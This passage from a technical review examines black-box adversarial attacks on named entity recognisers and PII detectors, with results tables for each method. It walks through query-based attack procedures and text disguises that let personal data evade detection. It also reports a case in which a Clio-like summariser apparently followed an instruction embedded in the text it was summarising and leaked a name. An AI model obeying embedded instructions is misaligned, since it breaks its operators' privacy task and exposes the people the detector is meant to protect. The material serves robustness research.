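| Both | The tag is now wrong | 0.43 | 0.33 |

With scores, the search can keep the second edit and look for another to add. Without them, neither edit looks better than the original sentence. If a sentence has 20 positions and 50 possible replacements for each, there are 475,000 ways to change two words. A customer who sees only the entities may have to try a large share of these combinations.

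Errors that need only one change are much easier to find. With ten eligible words and 50 synonyms each, a tester can try all 500 single replacements within SeqAttack's limit of 512 queries and watch for a change in the entities. One replacement was enough in more than three-quarters of the cases that Dirkson and colleagues found, so hiding the scores would make most of those errors slower to find but wouldn't prevent a tester from finding them.

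SeqAttack needs the probability of the correct tag only while the recogniser still predicts that tag, so the score of each token's top-scoring tag would be enough. The importance formula of Dirkson and colleagues also needs the correct tag's score after another tag scores higher. If a service reported only the top tag's score, a tester would have to change the formula.

Boucher and colleagues measured the effect of hiding scores, though not on their entity recogniser. They attacked a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tried to produce each of the three answers for 100 sentence pairs. With five changes, the attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when it could read the logits and 79.6% when it could read only the answer, a difference of about one attempt in 300. Scores helped more when the attack could make fewer changes,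 which fits the idea that scores are most useful to a search when successful edits are rare.

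## Which attacks need only the predicted entities?

When a service returns only entities and their types, which papers usually call the hard-label setting, its output stays the same until an edit causes an error. A tester therefore can't use SeqAttack's method of building up an attack from edits that each help a little. The tester can instead use edits that often cause an error on their own, or find another way to measure progress. Most work on this setting concerns text classifiers, but a few attacks target entity recognisers.

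### Repeating part of a name

The Virtual Boundary Attack by Yang and colleagues inserts a copy of an entity's first or last word elsewhere in the sentence. In one example, a model correctly labelled "Paul Fischer" as a person. After they inserted a second "Fischer" at the start of the sentence, the model no longer labelled the full name as a person.

The attack works as follows:

1. Run the recogniser on the original sentence and note the entities it finds.
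2. Rule out positions inside an entity or within two words of one, where the extra word could split a name or create a new one.
3. Insert the first or last word of an entity at one of the remaining positions and run the recogniser again.
4. Compare the new output with the original, ignoring the inserted word and the two words on either side. Any difference counts as a success (the spillover check).
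5. If there is no difference, hide the original entity behind a mask token, BERT's special symbol for a missing word, and run the recogniser again. If the label of the inserted word changes, this also counts as a success (the masking check).
6. Otherwise, try the next word or position.

The masking check tests whether a recogniser links the inserted word to the original name. In one example, a model labelled a stray "South" as a place when "South Korea" was in the sentence, but not when "South Korea" was masked.

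In a 24-word sentence with two entities, the attack can insert one of up to four boundary words at any of 24 positions, which gives at most 96 altered sentences. Each altered sentence takes two queries and the original takes one, so the maximum is 193 queries. The attack can't use positions near entities, however. If both names have two words and are well separated, each rules out six positions, leaving 48 altered sentences and at most 97 queries. The attack also stops at its first success, so it may use fewer.

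Yang and colleagues tested it on recognisers built from BERT and three related language models. It succeeded on roughly 55% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones. For the recogniser based on the larger RoBERTa, they also ran RockNER and CLARE:

| Attack | W-NUT 2017 | OntoNotes, English | MSRA, Chinese news | OntoNotes, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Boundary Attack | 67.1% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 86.9% |
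| RockNER | 64.3% | 17.1% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| CLARE | 55.5% | 55.0% | 56.4% | 40.7% |

The Virtual Boundary Attack was also over 90 times as fast as CLARE, and it adds only one word.

These rates must exclude most sentences without entities, because more than half of the English OntoNotes test sentences contain none. If calculated over all sentences, a rate of 73% would be about 35%.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, as in the entity attack of Dirkson and colleagues. If each of the 48 altered sentences in the example had an independent 2.7% chance of changing the output, the attack would succeed 73% of the time. The number of attempts also helps explain the higher rates in Chinese, where sentences are about twice as long and contain more entities. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower English rates to fewer possible insertions.

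They don't report a comparison with inserting unrelated words, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from repeating part of a name. The comparison with RockNER doesn't show this either, because RockNER can't keep trying changes until one works. RockNER's 17.1% on English OntoNotes is also surprisingly low, given that Jin and colleagues found that it lowered a BERT recogniser's F1 on OntoNotes by 36 points.

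### A changed answer may not be wrong

The attack doesn't use human labels. The spillover check compares the recogniser's new output with its old output, so if the insertion makes the recogniser find a name it had missed, the correction counts as a successful attack. This is a particular concern on W-NUT 2017, where recognisers make many mistakes on unaltered text. A tester who knows the correct entities can avoid this by attacking only sentences that the recogniser gets right.

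The masking check is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues argue that it avoids label shift because it tests only whether the inserted word keeps its label. But a change in that label can be reasonable. News stories often give a full name once and then use only the surname, so "Paul Fischer" is good evidence that a nearby "Fischer" is a person, and masking the full name removes that evidence. It's also unclear what the correct tag is for a surname inserted at random into a sentence.

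Much of the published success rate probably depends on this check. On English OntoNotes, attacks succeeded on 14.5% to 22.3% of entities under the spillover check, depending on the model, and on 51.0% to 55.4% under the masking check. Successes were also more common under the masking check on the other three datasets.

A customer may not be able to run the masking check as published, because a hosted service might treat the mask token as ordinary text. The token's capital letters could also look like an organisation's abbreviation. The customer could replace the name with a phrase such as "someone" or "the country" instead, but this would be a different test.

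With only the spillover check, the success rate would be much lower. For the RoBERTa recogniser on English OntoNotes, 17.1% of entities passed that check. Sentences with entities contain 2.45 on average, so if entities behaved independently, about 37% of those sentences would contain a success, compared with the published 70%. Successes under this check are more relevant to the owner of a PII detector, especially those in which a name loses its label.

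### Why repeating a boundary word might work

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that recognisers rely heavily on the first and last words of a name. When they masked those words in the Chinese MSRA data, the probability of the correct type fell more than five times as far as when they masked the words in between. On English OntoNotes, masking a boundary word lowered that probability by nearly 50%. A recogniser that has learned to treat "Fischer" as a sign of a person may then do so wherever the word occurs.

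The other explanation is that the error comes from the decoder, which turns the recogniser's internal numbers for each word into a tag. Yang and colleagues compared these numbers for the inserted word before and after masking the original name, and found a cosine similarity above 0.93 (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). They concluded that the numbers had hardly changed and that the decoder was too sensitive to small differences.

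A cosine similarity of 0.93 still allows a substantial change. If two vectors have the same length, their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-0.93)}\approx0.37$ times that length. Such a change could justify a different tag, so the result is weak evidence that the decoder is at fault.

They tried several defences based on these explanations. They masked boundary words during training, randomly set some of the decoder's input numbers for those words to zero (dropout), or added attacked sentences to the training data. The results for BERT-base on OntoNotes were:

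| Training | English, attack success | English, F1 | Chinese, attack success | Chinese, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.2% | 89.2% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| Mask 30% of boundary words | 63.7% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Mask 50% | 67.7% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| Mask 80% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 71.5% | 63.0% |
| Dropout at 50% | 70.8% | 88.7% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Add attacked sentences | 68.6% | 75.4% | 77.7% | 84.1% |

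None of these defenses solves the problem. Yang and colleagues recommend masking 50% of boundary words, but 30% worked better in English, and 50% made almost no difference in Chinese. Adding attacked sentences helped most in Chinese and lowered F1 only slightly there, but it lowered English F1 by nearly 14 points. This may be because Yang and colleagues labelled every inserted word O, which teaches the model that a word like "Fischer" is sometimes not part of a name.

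### Counting the entities that change

Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, adapted the attacks of Dirkson and colleagues to two Polish recognisers, Liner2 and WiNER, which he could access only through an interface that did not return logits. Liner2 uses a CRF with hand-designed features, and WiNER is built on a Polish version of RoBERTa.

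To rank the context words, he masked each one and counted how many predicted entities changed. A word's score was that count plus one. If masking "visited" in "Lee visited Jordan" changed only the label of "Jordan", "visited" would score 2. This identifies words that can change an entity on their own, but all other words tie at 1, including those that nearly change an entity.

The context attack replaced one word near a name with a similar word. The entity attack replaced a name with another of the same type. Walkowiak tested them on KPWr, a mixed collection of Polish texts, and CEN, a collection of texts about economics:

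| Dataset | Recogniser | F1 on unaltered text | F1 under context attack | F1 under entity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr | Liner2 | 86% | 84% | 76% |
| KPWr | WiNER | 89% | 85% | 71% |
| CEN | Liner2 | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| CEN | WiNER | 92% | 91% | 75% |

The context attack did much less damage than the score-guided attack of Dirkson and colleagues, which made the recogniser get 36% of CoNLL-2003 entities completely wrong. But the lack of access to scores may explain only part of the difference. Dirkson and colleagues changed several words if necessary and kept a version that caused an error, while Walkowiak changed one word at a time and averaged over up to five versions. He also included words outside names when calculating F1, which makes errors in names count for less.

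Walkowiak concluded that Liner2 is more robust because its F1 fell less. That wouldn't make it safer for removing personal data, because under the entity attack on CEN it missed 23.9% of names completely, compared with 6.5% for WiNER. But the share of names that WiNER found only in part rose from 4.5% to 20.3%. Results varied so much between sentences that small differences between these averages mean little.

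### Starting with an error and working back

Another approach makes many changes and then removes as many as possible. *TextHacker* (2022) describes an earlier attack on text classifiers that makes random synonym substitutions until the label flips, then uses a genetic algorithm to bring the altered text closer to the original. A genetic algorithm mixes candidates and keeps the best ones, much like Boucher and colleagues' differential evolution.

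This lets the tester track progress without any scores from the hidden model. Once a text causes an error, the tester can measure its similarity to the original locally and use the service only to check that the error is still there. Many later attacks use the same random starting method, including all the hard-label attacks compared in *LBA* (2026).

*Textual Adversarial Attacks on Named Entity Recognition* applies the idea to recognisers. Its method generates random altered sentences, narrows the search and improves the sentences with a genetic algorithm. The abstract reports that the altered sentences effectively reduce the model's accuracy, but it gives no figures for the success rate, the number of queries or the number of words changed, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works on names.

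Label shift is a serious risk for this approach. Suppose a random start turns "Lee visited Jordan on Friday" into "Lee met Jordan on Saturday", and the recogniser now labels Jordan a person. The search restores "Friday", which brings the sentence closer to the original and keeps the new label. It leaves "met" in place because restoring "visited" would bring back the old label. The result is "Lee met Jordan on Friday", where "person" is probably the correct label for Jordan.

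### Estimating a score from yes-or-no answers

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. They look for a small set of words, *S*, that holds the model's answer in place. To test a set, they keep its words, randomly mask others and record how often the answer stays the same:

$$p_S=\Pr\big(f(z)=f(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is a randomly masked version that keeps the words in *S*, and *f* is the model's answer. In an invented NER version, the model still labels "Jordan" a place in 19 of 20 masked sentences that keep "visited" (an estimate of 0.95), but in only 11 of 20 that keep "Lee" (0.55), so the attack would try to replace "visited" first.

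This turns yes-or-no answers into a graded measure, but each estimate takes 20 queries. To reduce the number of queries, the attack uses a bandit algorithm that allocates more queries to sets whose estimates are too close to compare. The attack then replaces the chosen words with near-synonyms.

With 100 queries per text, the attack succeeded on 9.7% to 47.5% of texts against BERT classifiers, depending on the dataset, and on 34.9% to 88.7% against Google's Gemma 3, used without task-specific training. As in the NER studies of gradients, choosing words at random did nearly as well as ranking them by importance. Against an LSTM classifier, random choice lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 46.0% on film reviews.

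Different attacks also succeed on different texts. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, ran three existing hard-label attacks in sequence, moving to the next when one failed. They used a local BERT model and film reviews to choose the sequence, then applied it unchanged to other models and datasets. Two of the hidden models also appear in *PivotAttack*:

| Dataset | Average length | Hidden model | PivotAttack, 100 queries | OASIS, 1,000 queries |
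|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 8 words | DistilBERT | 32.4% | 44.8% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 8 words | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 133 words | DistilBERT | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 133 words | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 64.2% |

The studies used separately trained models and different limits on the edits, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the large gap on Yelp makes sense, since 100 queries aren't enough to test each word of a 133-word review.

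The order of attacks matters because they share the query limit. OASIS runs three attacks in sequence. On a dataset of questions from Yahoo, its first attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of texts against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, and the full sequence succeeded on 56.5%, so the other two attacks added less than a percentage point. A different sequence that ran the same attack second succeeded on only 27.3%, perhaps because the attack before it had used most of the queries.

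Neither paper tests entity recognition. The short sentences in NER datasets should shorten the search, but a tester would have to choose a target entity and decide which kinds of error count as a flip. At the Google price that He and colleagues used, about $1 per thousand queries, testing 500 sentences with a limit of 1,000 queries each would cost up to $500. Checking whether the correct labels had changed could take more effort than running the attack.

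### Asking a language model for its confidence

If the recogniser is a general language model, the tester can ask it to rate its confidence. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, used this to attack classifiers based on the open-weight models Llama 3 and Mistral. They asked the model for several guesses, then asked it to rate its confidence in each one from "Lowest" to "Highest". They converted these ratings into points from 1 to 5 and divided each label's points by the total, with small constants added.

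Suppose a model's guesses for "Jordan" are place with high confidence (4 points), place with medium confidence (3) and person with low confidence (2). Ignoring the constants, the score for place is 7/9, or 0.78. If an edit reduces place to 5 of 9 points, the score falls to 0.56. The attack keeps the edit even though place is still the top answer.

This attack had a higher success rate than the hard-label attacks they compared it with on all three datasets and both models. The figures for Llama 3 were:

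| Task | Elicited confidence | Best hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| News topics | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| True-or-false questions | 45.7% | 29.7% |

On the film reviews, the confidence attack needed 26 queries on average when it succeeded, compared with 83 for the best hard-label attack. Over all attempts, including failures, it used more, 22 compared with 11. Each confidence estimate takes two prompts, so the number of calls to the model may be higher still if the paper counts both as one query.

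Stated confidence isn't a direct replacement for logits, because a model can report lower confidence without changing its answer, as Obadinma and Zhu (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Lowering the top label's logit below another label's, by contrast, must change the answer. Obadinma and Zhu ranked words by how much removing each one lowered the stated confidence. Their attacks aimed only to lower confidence and reduced the average by up to 30%, but they often changed answers too.

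For NER, a tester would need a confidence rating for each entity, since a single rating for the whole list wouldn't show which entity had become less certain. Formento and colleagues leave confidence ratings for individual tokens to future work. The method also requires control over the prompt, which customers don't have if a service accepts only a document and returns a fixed list of entities.

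## What can a test set built without querying the model reveal?

A tester can also write all the altered sentences in advance and run each one through the recogniser once. This test needs no scores or search, and the same sentences work on any service that returns entities. It can show how often a given kind of change causes errors. But because the sentences aren't adapted to the recogniser's output, the test may miss the changes that would most reduce that recogniser's accuracy.

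### Unfamiliar names in familiar sentences

Lin and colleagues used RockNER to turn the OntoNotes test set into a harder one called OntoRock. The program replaces entities with others from the same narrow Wikidata class. For example, it might replace Beijing with Bari, in Italy, because both belong to the class "big city". For people, it instead combines random first, middle and last names. Lin and colleagues checked the classes by hand and removed entities that the program had linked to the wrong Wikidata entry.

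To change the context, the program blanks out up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence, and BERT fills the gaps. The program uses BERT's guesses ranked between 100th and 200th, which are less predictable than its top guesses but usually still grammatical.

They tested six recognisers. BLSTM-CRF is the design of Lample and colleagues, and spaCy, Stanza and Flair are open-source toolkits. The table gives F1:

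| Recogniser | Unaltered text | Context words changed | Entities changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6% | 77.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% |
| spaCy | 87.3% | 81.8% | 43.9% | 40.1% |
| Stanza | 87.9% | 83.0% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| BERT with a CRF | 90.6% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Flair | 90.7% | 86.1% | 59.6% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa with a CRF | 92.4% | 87.2% | 63.4% | 58.5% |

OntoRock's sentences are fixed, but Lin and colleagues queried recognisers while choosing them. They gave each candidate name to the recognisers under test as a sentence of its own, and kept only the names that the recognisers got wrong. They also tried the altered contexts on BLSTM-CRF and selected versions that lowered its performance. OntoRock is therefore a test built without querying the model only when it is used on other recognisers. The results for the six recognisers in the table come from names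 chosen to be difficult, and a typical unfamiliar name would probably cause fewer errors.

The effect of this selection is visible in the context results, where BLSTM-CRF lost 7.3 points and the other five recognisers lost between 4.6 and 5.5. Sentences chosen for their effect on one recogniser thus also harmed the others, which is some of the little evidence on transfer between entity recognisers. But Lin and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen contexts, so it's unclear how much the selection added to the losses.

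The OntoRock results suggest that recognisers tend to memorise names instead of reasoning from context. About 68% of the distinct entity words in the original test set also occur in entities in the training set, compared with 31% in OntoRock. Changing the entities lowered performance far more than changing the context. In one example, the best recogniser labelled a radio station as a person even though it came just after the words "a host of".

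But the results also show that recognisers make some use of context. RoBERTa still found 64% of the entities after the replacement. If it got many of those names wrong when they stood alone, the surrounding sentence must have helped.

The fall in F1 also overstates how much personal information would leak. RoBERTa gave no label to 10.8% of the replaced entities, compared with 7.1% of those the program left unchanged. The share of entities with correct boundaries but the wrong type rose much more, from 4.5% to 14.3%. The largest increase in confusion was between places such as countries and cities and natural features such as mountain ranges. A PII detector that blacks out every type of entity would remove both kinds of place.

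Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by training on altered sentences. The best method replaced the letters of each name with random ones but kept the capitalisation, so the recogniser had to rely on the context. It raised F1 on the entity version from 63.4% to 66.3%, recovering about a tenth of the loss.

### The same sentence with names from different countries

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran a better-controlled test of names in *Entity-Switched Datasets*. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, such as "John Smith", and repeated this with 20 names for each group. The groups came from the 15 most populous countries. The United States had two, one with common names and one with harder names, including some that could be places ("Madison") or ordinary words ("Brown"). The context never changed, so any difference between the groups came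 from the names.

The table shows the share of words in people's names that three recognisers labelled correctly:

| Names | Network that reads words | Network that reads words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 96.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| United States, common | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| India | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Nigeria | 92.2% | 96.6% | 90.2% |
| United States, difficult | 87.4% | 87.9% | 88.5% |
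| Indonesia | 84.6% | 91.0% | 85.8% |
| Vietnam | 78.2% | 78.5% | 84.2% |

Substituting common American names raised recall above its original level, so replacing names did no harm by itself. RockNER has no such control. Scores varied even more between individual names than between countries. The recogniser that reads whole words had an F1 of 98.4% with "Chris Collins" but 37.9% with the Vietnamese name "My On", which is also two English words.

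BERT missed more of the Nigerian and Ethiopian names than the two older networks did, despite scoring higher on the original test set. A company that chose its PII detector by benchmark score could therefore protect some of its customers less well.

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced places and organisations. They first sorted the organisations by hand into categories such as bank, newspaper and political party, so that each replacement would make sense in context. When all the entities were Vietnamese, BERT's F1 fell from 94.4% to 88.2%, and the word-based network's fell from 91.2% to 73.6%.

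BERT's 6-point loss is much smaller than its 31-point loss on OntoRock's replaced entities. The two tests differ in entity types, and Agarwal and colleagues scored words while Lin and colleagues scored whole entities. But Agarwal and colleagues also picked common names from public lists without first trying them on a recogniser, so the way names were selected probably explains part of the gap.

Walkowiak's entity attack on two Polish recognisers supports the same conclusion, though his before-and-after figures for missed names are less reliable. On KPWr, the CRF recogniser Liner2 missed 33.6% of names before the attack and 22.2% after it. An attack is unlikely to make a recogniser notice more names, so the two figures may not cover the same names. There is less evidence for other languages. In *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023)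 found that recognisers for English, German and Hindi were not very robust to small changes either.

### Capitals and misplaced names

In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, Das and Paik (2022) stress that their tests need no white-box access. They wrote four simple rules for altering text and applied them to five English datasets, which included news, Wikipedia articles and text from Indian websites. They then ran four open-source recognisers: Flair, spaCy, Stanford's CoreNLP and a BERT model from the DeepPavlov library. They counted only names of people, places and organisations.

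Their first rule changes all capital letters to lowercase, as people often do in chat messages. This rarely changes the correct label, although "US" does become "us". Every recogniser's F1 fell sharply. Among those that normally use capitals, BERT held up best, closely followed by Flair. A version of CoreNLP trained to ignore capitals did considerably better on such text.

Another rule capitalises about as many random words as there are words in names. This imitates text from scanned documents, where capitals are unreliable, and can lead the recogniser to label ordinary words as entities. It did slightly less damage than removing capitals. Trying to restore the correct capitals before running CoreNLP worked less well than using the version of CoreNLP that ignores capitals.

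The remaining rules concern context, and their results are much harder to interpret. One replaces each entity with an entity of a different class, so "Alice flew to London" could become "London flew to Alice". In describing the method, Das and Paik imply that Alice is still a person and that the new context may cause the recogniser to mislabel her. But when they explain the results, they fault recognisers for labelling Alice as a person regardless of context. On that second reading, the rule deliberately introduces label shift. The size of the drop in F1 depends on which label is correct.

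The last rule moves entities to random places in the text, which usually makes it ungrammatical. They count misclassification here as good behaviour, because a recogniser that relies on context should do worse when the context makes no sense. Flair's F1 fell most, which they take as a point in its favour. The owner of a PII detector would probably disagree, because a customer's name in a garbled log file is still personal information and the software should still remove it.

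### Unusual formats and a tagger from 2026

OpenAI Privacy Filter is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and compute its gradients. For its model card, however, de Bourcy and colleagues used prebuilt tests that would work equally well on a hidden model. They had other language models write sentences that contained personal information in unusual formats:

| Format | Example of the change | Examples | Precision | Recall |
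|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing | Gaps inside a password | 270 | 70% | 63% |
| Digits as words | "two six eight" in a phone number | 156 | 72% | 67% |
| Phonetic alphabet | "charlie oscar" for "co" | 115 | 27% | 69% |
| Line breaks | An email address over several lines | 219 | 45% | 81% |
| Symbol substitution | A lookalike character in a name | 247 | 82% | 91% |
| Very short names | "J. Lin" | 24 | 89% | 96% |
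| Spelled-out separators | "[dot]" in a web address | 85 | 56% | 98% |

On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial documents, recall was 98%. The comparison suggests that odd spacing hides far more information than lookalike characters do. But the documents and the short test sentences differ in other ways, and the model card doesn't include results for the same sentences in their normal format. The smallest group is also weak evidence because it has only 24 examples, so a score of 96% means one miss.

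Low precision also causes problems. In the phonetic alphabet, "charlie" and "oscar" look like first names, so the model wrongly labels them as people. When a line break splits a web address that contains someone's name, the model may label the pieces as people and miss the address.

De Bourcy and colleagues also measured how much the model relies on context. They wrote sentences with a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number: ..."), with the clue after it, and with no clue at all:

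| Type of information | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

The model recognised most names without any context, so it must rely heavily on their form. It needed a clue to recognise most phone numbers and dates. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because nothing about a bare date shows whether it is somebody's birthday. The low figure for addresses is more worrying, since a clue came right before them. (For what appears to be the same set of 1,181 sentences with the clue first, another table in the model card gives an overall recall of 96% and not 86%.)

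Some of the tests contain label shift. In one group of sentences, personal information has a misleading description, and the model found 69% of the items. One of these sentences introduces an email address with the words "my personal email address below" and then the false description "a painting title", so the address is clearly personal. But another describes a 12-digit number only as a series of dice rolls, and the answer key treats it as a gift card number, which no reader could know.

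### Three PII detectors that fail differently

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared three common ways of finding personal information: spaCy's standard English recogniser; Presidio, a Microsoft tool that uses fixed patterns to find items such as card numbers; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model that they simply asked to list the personal information in each text.

They first wrote 100 clean examples. They then wrote 560 messy ones, with typos, missing punctuation, slang, abbreviations or a mixture of English and Spanish. The table gives recall on the clean and the messy examples:

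| Type of information | spaCy, clean → messy | Presidio, clean → messy | Qwen, clean → messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 97% → 95% | 97% → 95% | 73% → 78% |
| Locations | 73% → 46% | 73% → 46% | 94% → 47% |
| Social security numbers | Not supported | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92% |
| Credit card numbers | Not supported | 90% → 70% | 100% → 54% |
| Phone numbers | Not supported | 80% → 76% | 100% → 100% |

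Location recall fell to about 46% in all three systems, but the three results are not independent. Presidio uses spaCy by default to find people and places, so its figures match spaCy's exactly.

The two models also miss locations for different reasons. The program that filled in the examples invented many of the towns, such as "Kellieborough", and spaCy often missed them or labeled a name like "East David" as a person. Qwen usually detected the town but included it in a longer address, as in "588 Erickson Hills Suite 055 South Brandytown, PA". The scoring counts this as a missed location, but software that blacks out the address would also remove the town.

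The same goes for credit card numbers that Qwen labelled as social security numbers. Zafar and Nowaczyk warn that even the best system fails to detect 21.3% of the personal information, but that figure includes items that Qwen found and put in the wrong category. Their scoring can also overstate success because it accepts any overlap with the correct item, so an answer that covers a first name and leaves the surname exposed would pass.

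Other failures would leak information. Presidio's patterns missed email addresses written as "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with an extension. Qwen returned an empty list for one slangy message that contained a name and an email address. In 14 of the 560 messy examples, the program could not read the format of Qwen's answer, so it would have removed nothing.

Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three kinds of system and combining their answers. Since the systems make different mistakes, this should find more personal information, but it would also include all their false alarms. More than half of the birth dates Presidio reported in the messy examples were wrong, because it treated many ordinary numbers as dates.

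Qwen2.5-3B is also a small model, much older than the best systems of 2026, and it was not trained for the task. Its results don't show how a leading language model would do.

### Names that resemble something else

A test set built without querying the model can reveal differences between recognisers that standard benchmark scores do not show. The test set in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* measures whether recognisers judge a name by its appearance when the context indicates a different entity type. Recognisers built on BERT did significantly better on it than older networks with a CRF, although the two had similar scores on standard benchmarks.

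Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, extended the idea to large language models. They collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Albanir", for example, is a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". They inserted each name into five short texts that would make sense for both a person and a thing, and compared the results with those for 200 popular American first names. The table gives recall for some of the systems:

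| System | Popular names | All ambiguous names | Names resembling places | Names resembling minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 97% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 85% | 10% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 93% | 41% |
| PrivateAI, a commercial tool | 99.5% | 72% | 99% | 18% |

Newer models have closed much of the gap. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names with no false positives.

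The answer key relies on facts outside the text. One example begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." Adomite is a name that people have, and no such mineral exists, but a reader who doesn't know this could reasonably guess that it's a substance. When 204 volunteers read texts with names that the models often got wrong, they labelled 66% of the names as people, but only 33% of the names that resembled minerals.

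The results may therefore reflect how a model handles doubt more than how well it understands text. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider that unusual words could be names, and giving it one example, raised its recall on the ambiguous names from 78% to 95%. The example closely resembled the test, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Still, it suggests that instructing a language-model PII detector to treat doubtful words as names can reduce such misses.

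### Messy text and deliberate attacks

Many of these changes occur without hostile intent. People write "john at gmail dot com" to hide their address from spam programs, and type phone numbers with odd gaps. Someone could make the same changes to get information past a PII detector. Walkowiak gives the example of an attacker who manipulates documents so that confidential information survives anonymisation. The text alone may not show whether the writer meant to evade a detector.

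What a test result means depends on how the changes to the text were chosen. For ordinary messy text, the owner of a PII detector needs to know how often the changes customers make cause a miss, whereas an attacker needs only one change that works. Suppose each odd way of spacing a password had an independent 37% chance of hiding it from Privacy Filter, in line with the recall of 63%. An attacker who tried four of them would have an 84% chance of finding at least one that worked. Because the model is public, the attacker could try them on a private copy.

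Text can also contain instructions that nobody meant as an attack. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. Pham and colleagues rebuilt part of Clio from its published prompts and tested it. Simulated users asked for help rephrasing a text that contained an ambiguous name, and the name appeared in 3.9% of the summaries. When the users also asked the assistant to keep the name intact, the share rose to 18.2%. Claude had apparently followed an instruction in the text it was only supposed to summarise. For popular names, the request made no difference.

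Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tried to measure messy text and deliberate attacks separately. They used a language model to write about 17,000 texts, then ran Presidio and two open-source detectors, Piiranha and Starpii. The table shows how often each one found no personal information at all in texts that named the type of information they contained:

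| Kind of text | Piiranha | Presidio | Starpii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22% | 3% | 54% |
| Messy | 7% | 1% | 26% |
| Deliberately misleading | 19% | 4% | 69% |

All three detectors failed less often on messy text than on misleading text or even simple text, which suggests a problem with the measure. A detector passed if it found any one item in a text, so texts with more items were easier. The language model may have put more items into the messy texts, which imitated emails and social media posts.

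Singh and Narayanan also discarded every text in which the intended item didn't appear exactly as specified, about 30% of the total. This check was sensible for most of the test, but in the misleading texts it would have removed cases where the language model had disguised the item itself, as a real attacker might.

### Weaknesses that a fixed set misses

A fixed test set normally contains one replacement for each name, so it measures the damage from a typical replacement. A recogniser can do well on such a test and still be easily fooled by someone who can keep trying replacements, as Dirkson and colleagues did in their entity attack.

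Rare weaknesses are even harder to find this way. If a recogniser makes a certain mistake in one sentence out of a thousand, a set of 560 sentences has only a 43% chance of containing even one example. A single failure would also look like an ordinary error. The tester would have to suspect a pattern and write similar sentences to check it, which would turn the test into a search with prediction-only access.

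Knowing how a system works can directly reveal a weakness. Anyone can read Presidio's public patterns and see which phone formats they don't cover, but someone who builds a test set without reading them has to think of including phone extensions to find that gap.

In another example, De Bourcy and colleagues gave Privacy Filter texts that first announced that "marigold" would stand for an account number and revealed the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew, which they attribute to a lack of such examples in the training data. But the model's design also sets a limit, because in each of its eight layers a token can draw on information from at most 128 tokens away on either side. An announcement more than 1,024 tokens before the number therefore can't affect the number's logits. A tester with only the results would see recall decline but might never learn that the model cannot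 succeed beyond a certain distance.

Published test sets also lose value over time, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score may then show only that the recogniser has learned those sentences. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) describes new test sets based on OntoNotes that are available only to groups licensed to use the original data. The restriction exists because of the licence, but it also makes the sentences less likely to end up in training data. An auditor can get stronger protection by publishing the method and writing new sentences for each test.

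## What have tests of commercial services found?

Amazon and Microsoft return a confidence score with every entity their services find, so customers have somewhat more than prediction-only access. These scores could guide a search for errors, although they cover only the entities a service reports. Research teams in 2021 and 2023 instead simply altered sentences, sent them to the services and checked the returned entities. Both teams found many errors, but Microsoft has since replaced its model.

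### What a customer receives

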